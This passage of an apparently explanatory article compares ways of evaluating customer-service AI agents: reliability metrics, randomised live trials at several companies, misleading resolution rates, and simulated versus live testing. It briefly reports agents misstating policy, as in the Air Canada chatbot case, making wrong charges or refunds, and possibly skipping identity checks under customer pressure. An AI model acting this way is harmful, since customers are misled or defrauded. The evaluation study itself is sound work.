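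One measure of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. An agent that passes each task 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that always fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

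Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways to approach a task. The researchers turned off random variation in the models' word choice where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing the success rate under altered conditions by the normal rate, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. Most models handled tool failures and changes to the format of dates and field names well. Rewording a request without changing its meaning lowered success rates more. The leading models' scores fell only slightly on the τ-bench airline tasks, but several fell sharply on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench offers few valid actions, which limits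 the damage from misreading a request, whereas on GAIA a misreading can lead an agent to start a completely different search.

They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after a task. In recent models, average confidence is closer to the actual success rate. But a company can use these ratings to decide which cases to pass to staff only if the agent is less confident about the attempts that failed. Newer models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

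Over two years, the researchers' combined measure of consistency, robustness and confidence improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily on both. They scored rule violations separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. The newest models committed the fewest violations, and the most common kind was an incorrect charge or refund. GPT-4o judged the violations, and the airline results come from only 26 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

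Consistency matters more when an agent's output goes straight to customers than when staff check it first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Studies of software that drafts replies for staff therefore can't establish how well an agent would serve customers by itself, because a person can correct the draft. In the live trials below, agents replied to customers directly.

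### Trials against older bots

The closest of these trials to the experiments in earlier sections tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about a referral programme at their company, T-Tech. The agent could look up rules and customer records but couldn't change anything.

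The main part of the reward was the share of the agent's factual claims that its retrieved evidence supported, multiplied by a score that rose as the agent covered more of the verified facts in a human operator's reply to the same customer. Penalties for broken rules, missed requests and excessively long attempts then reduced the total. The agent was trained and deployed on the same job, so the results aren't evidence of transfer, but they show what this kind of training can achieve with real customers.

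T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the trained agent or to its existing bot, which followed 20 scripted scenarios. The trial lasted eight days and covered about 35,300 conversations.

| Measure | Scripted bot | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Conversations in which the customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| New contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
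| New contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The share of customers who asked for a person hardly changed, so most of the handovers the agent avoided were ones customers hadn't requested. Repeat contact fell, which suggests that the agent wasn't just leaving more problems unsolved. Staff also spent 30% less time per customer. The small drop in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant, and customers rated only about one conversation in ten.

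The agent had a new knowledge base and one new tool as well as new training, and the trial can't separate their effects. An earlier nine-day trial with 19,118 customers gives a better idea of what the reward contributed. In one of its five groups, an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5 closed 82.2% of conversations without staff. In another, the GRPO agent closed 84.4%. Reviewers checked 800 conversations from each agent and found critical errors in 3.1% of the imitation agent's and 0.9% of the GRPO agent's.

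The agent kept its high automation rate after launch, with weekly averages of 84.4% to 87.8%. Satisfaction was 4.08 to 4.10, lower than in the trial, and reviewers found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 conversations. The agent didn't necessarily get worse, since the mix of customers may have changed, but the trial may have somewhat overstated its performance.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports two live tests of an agent that handles requests about payment cards at the bank Nubank. The agent raised the share of sessions completed without the customer asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points over an earlier, narrower agent. Satisfaction, measured as the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones, rose by 36.7 points. The bank later replaced the agent's model with an open-weight Qwen model, which raised that share of sessions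 by another 8.8 points but did not significantly change satisfaction.

Airbnb's results are less conclusive. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign in which one model decides what to do and a smaller one writes the reply. In a small live test, replies that handed the customer to staff fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and replies that only suggested a handover fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, but the number of customers who reached staff stayed about the same. The share of customers who solved their problem themselves rose by an estimated 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

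These trials support the claim that modern agents can do better than the bots they replace. Comparisons with people are rarer. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) covers five Nubank agents and reports satisfaction about 1 to 10 points lower for most of them than for expert staff. That is a good result for an automated service, although the gap can also reflect differences in the cases that agents and staff receive.

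### A trial against human staff

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on Taobao, its shopping platform, comparing agent-led customer service with service by people alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers. For 302 of the workers, an agent led the chats that Alibaba had classified as suitable, while the worker supervised and could take over. The other workers handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were classified as suitable, and these involved standard problems, so the selection favoured the agent.

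In these chats, the agent and its supervisors were about 15% faster than staff alone, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher. This difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, which used daily data, but it was when the researchers analysed the data by hour.

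The agent finished 35% of its chats alone. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of outcome with similar chats handled entirely by staff. The paper's text treats its logarithmic estimates of time as percentages. The time figures below convert those estimates into ordinary percentages, so they differ from the paper's.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Time | Repeat contact | Rating |
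|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| The supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

Chats that the agent finished alone account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, though an automation rate would count them all as successes. Customers didn't come back more often after these chats. Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication is probably the reason for the lower ratings.

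Frustrated customers were the hardest to win back. Workers who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, perhaps because they thought it was too late to help. Software usually flagged problems late in the conversation, whereas supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results. But part of the difference comes from matching angry customers' chats with staff chats on the same sort of problem, since many customers in the staff chats may not have been angry. This doesn't affect the overall fall of 0.41 points, because Alibaba assigned the workers at random.

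Workers with an agent gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contact. Alibaba gave the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

### When "resolved" means that the customer left

Companies often count a case as resolved if it ends without help from staff, even if the customer gave up. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a live system handled 45% of sessions automatically. That figure includes sessions that timed out while the system was waiting for the customer to reply. If the customer wrote again later, the system counted it as a new session.

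Suppose 100 customers contact a company. The agent solves the problem for 60, passes 20 to staff, and gives the other 20 such unhelpful answers that they leave. Its automation rate is 80%. If ten of those who left return the next day and the agent solves their problem, the company may record 90 automated sessions out of 110, or 82%, so the bad answers slightly raised the rate. A vendor's "resolution rate" is hard to interpret unless the vendor explains how it counts customers who stop replying and customers who return.

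Stoianov and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling their measure automation and reporting repeat contact separately. Their figures don't give the share of problems solved, because some customers who returned may have had a new question and some who stayed away may have given up. If both rates cover the same conversations, between 52% and 71% of the agent's conversations ended without staff involvement and without new contact in the next 48 hours, depending on how many of the returning customers had dealt only with the agent. For the scripted bot, the range is 29% to 63%.

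A low escalation rate can be misleading too, since some cases should go to staff. For this reason, *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving live service agents, uses customer satisfaction as its main live measure and treats escalation as secondary. Satisfaction scores are also incomplete, because most customers don't give one. At Alibaba, only 17% of chats had a rating. Reporting automation, repeat contact, satisfaction and reviewed errors together makes it easier to notice when an agent does well on one measure but fails on another.

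### Simulated scores checked against live results

At least one study has compared simulated and live scores for the same customer-service agents. Alcobaça and colleagues took four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had used with customers. For each version, they collected 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. GPT-4.1 Mini judged all the conversations on the same five questions, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data.

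The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. A simpler simulator, in which one model played the customer and another imitated the bank's tools, ranked the best version last. How a company builds its simulator can therefore determine which agent it launches.

Four versions are too few for firm conclusions. With four unrelated pairs of scores, a correlation of 0.74 or more, in either direction, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The same model also judged both the simulated and the real conversations, so the result shows that they had similar faults according to that model. It doesn't show that the simulation predicted customer satisfaction or the share of customers who needed help from staff.

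The simulated customers also wrote much more than the real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Seven experts who read a mixture of the two correctly identified 84% of the real conversations and 70% of the simulated ones. The simulator was still useful for comparing versions.

Nubank's live successes came from agents that had done well in simulation. The bank screened 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations before choosing the Qwen model. The model's later success with customers supports that choice, but the bank didn't test the rejected combinations live, so nobody knows whether one of them would have done better. In simulation, the chosen model also failed on one measure 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for its predecessor, so the bank revised the model's instructions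 to reduce these failures before the live test.

A study of online shopping gives further reason for caution. *UserArena* (2026) tested whether eight simulators could predict the change in how often people clicked in a live experiment on two ways of ranking products, with 5,000 users for each. For example, if clicks rose by 2 points with real users and 1 point with simulated ones, the simulator captured half of the effect. All eight simulators missed the real effect to some extent, and large general-purpose models weren't reliably realistic without training on shoppers' behaviour.

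Other kinds of offline test can also pick the wrong agent. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues trained another version of their agent with a reward for matching the content and style of operators' standard answers. A model judge that they had checked against human ratings chose this version in 74% of decided comparisons. With real customers, this version closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, while the version it was compared with closed 84.4%.

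Accuracy was a better guide in that case. The version with the operators' style had unsupported or incorrect statements in 23.5% of its offline answers, against 8.6% for the other. But accuracy didn't fully predict live results either. GPT-5.5 had such statements in 17.5% of its answers, yet it closed 85.2% of live conversations, slightly more than any of the trained agents. The offline tests used single replies to real customers' messages, so they couldn't capture how a customer would react.

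Replaying old conversations predicted one narrow result at Airbnb. When Zhao and colleagues ran the new design on customers' recorded messages, it suggested contacting staff less often, and it did the same in the live test. A replay can show what an agent would say next, but not how the customer would respond.

### What live service adds

A τ-bench agent has all the information it needs to solve a task correctly, except in the occasional faulty task, but real agents often lack some of it. When Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in operators' replies, the agent's documents and records fully supported only 74.8% of them. About half of the remaining claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete. An agent that learned to imitate these replies could state facts it had no way to know.

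Rules and software also change while an agent is in use, but a test normally keeps both fixed so that scores stay comparable. T-Tech's eight-day trial and five weeks of monitoring are too short to show how its agent copes with new products and offers, as the researchers acknowledge. Nubank's simulator imitates the bank's tools, so it can't reveal delays or faults in the systems behind them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals and changing the tools and data between runs.

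The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied also lacked realistic frustration, and at Alibaba, frustration was associated with the worst outcomes. An agent trained only with patient customers gets no practice at noticing that someone is about to give up. Rewarding it for finding the right answer doesn't train this skill either, unless the reward also depends on how the customer feels.

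Some customers may pretend to be someone else, invent a promise from a manager or threaten a complaint to get an exception. Rabanser and colleagues check τ-bench conversations for agents that skip identity checks or give in to such pressure, but they don't test deliberate attacks. T-Tech's agent can only read records, so we can't infer from its low rate of critical errors how an agent that can send money would handle a fraudster.

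A rare error can do more harm than many ordinary failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who needed to travel to a family funeral. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, even after the trip. Air Canada's rules didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. He took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. It held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

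That conversation could easily have counted as a success at first, because the customer got a clear answer and bought a ticket. The failure appeared only when he asked for the refund. Measures such as satisfaction right after a chat or repeat contact within two days would probably have missed it.

Errors this serious may also be too rare for a test to find. Running each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks eight times produces 920 conversations. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 conversations, there is a 91% chance that none of the 920 will contain it. T-Tech's reviewers examined 722 conversation segments in their final check for critical errors, and there is a 93% chance that a mistake this rare would not have appeared in any of them. Over a million conversations, the agent would make the mistake about 100 times.
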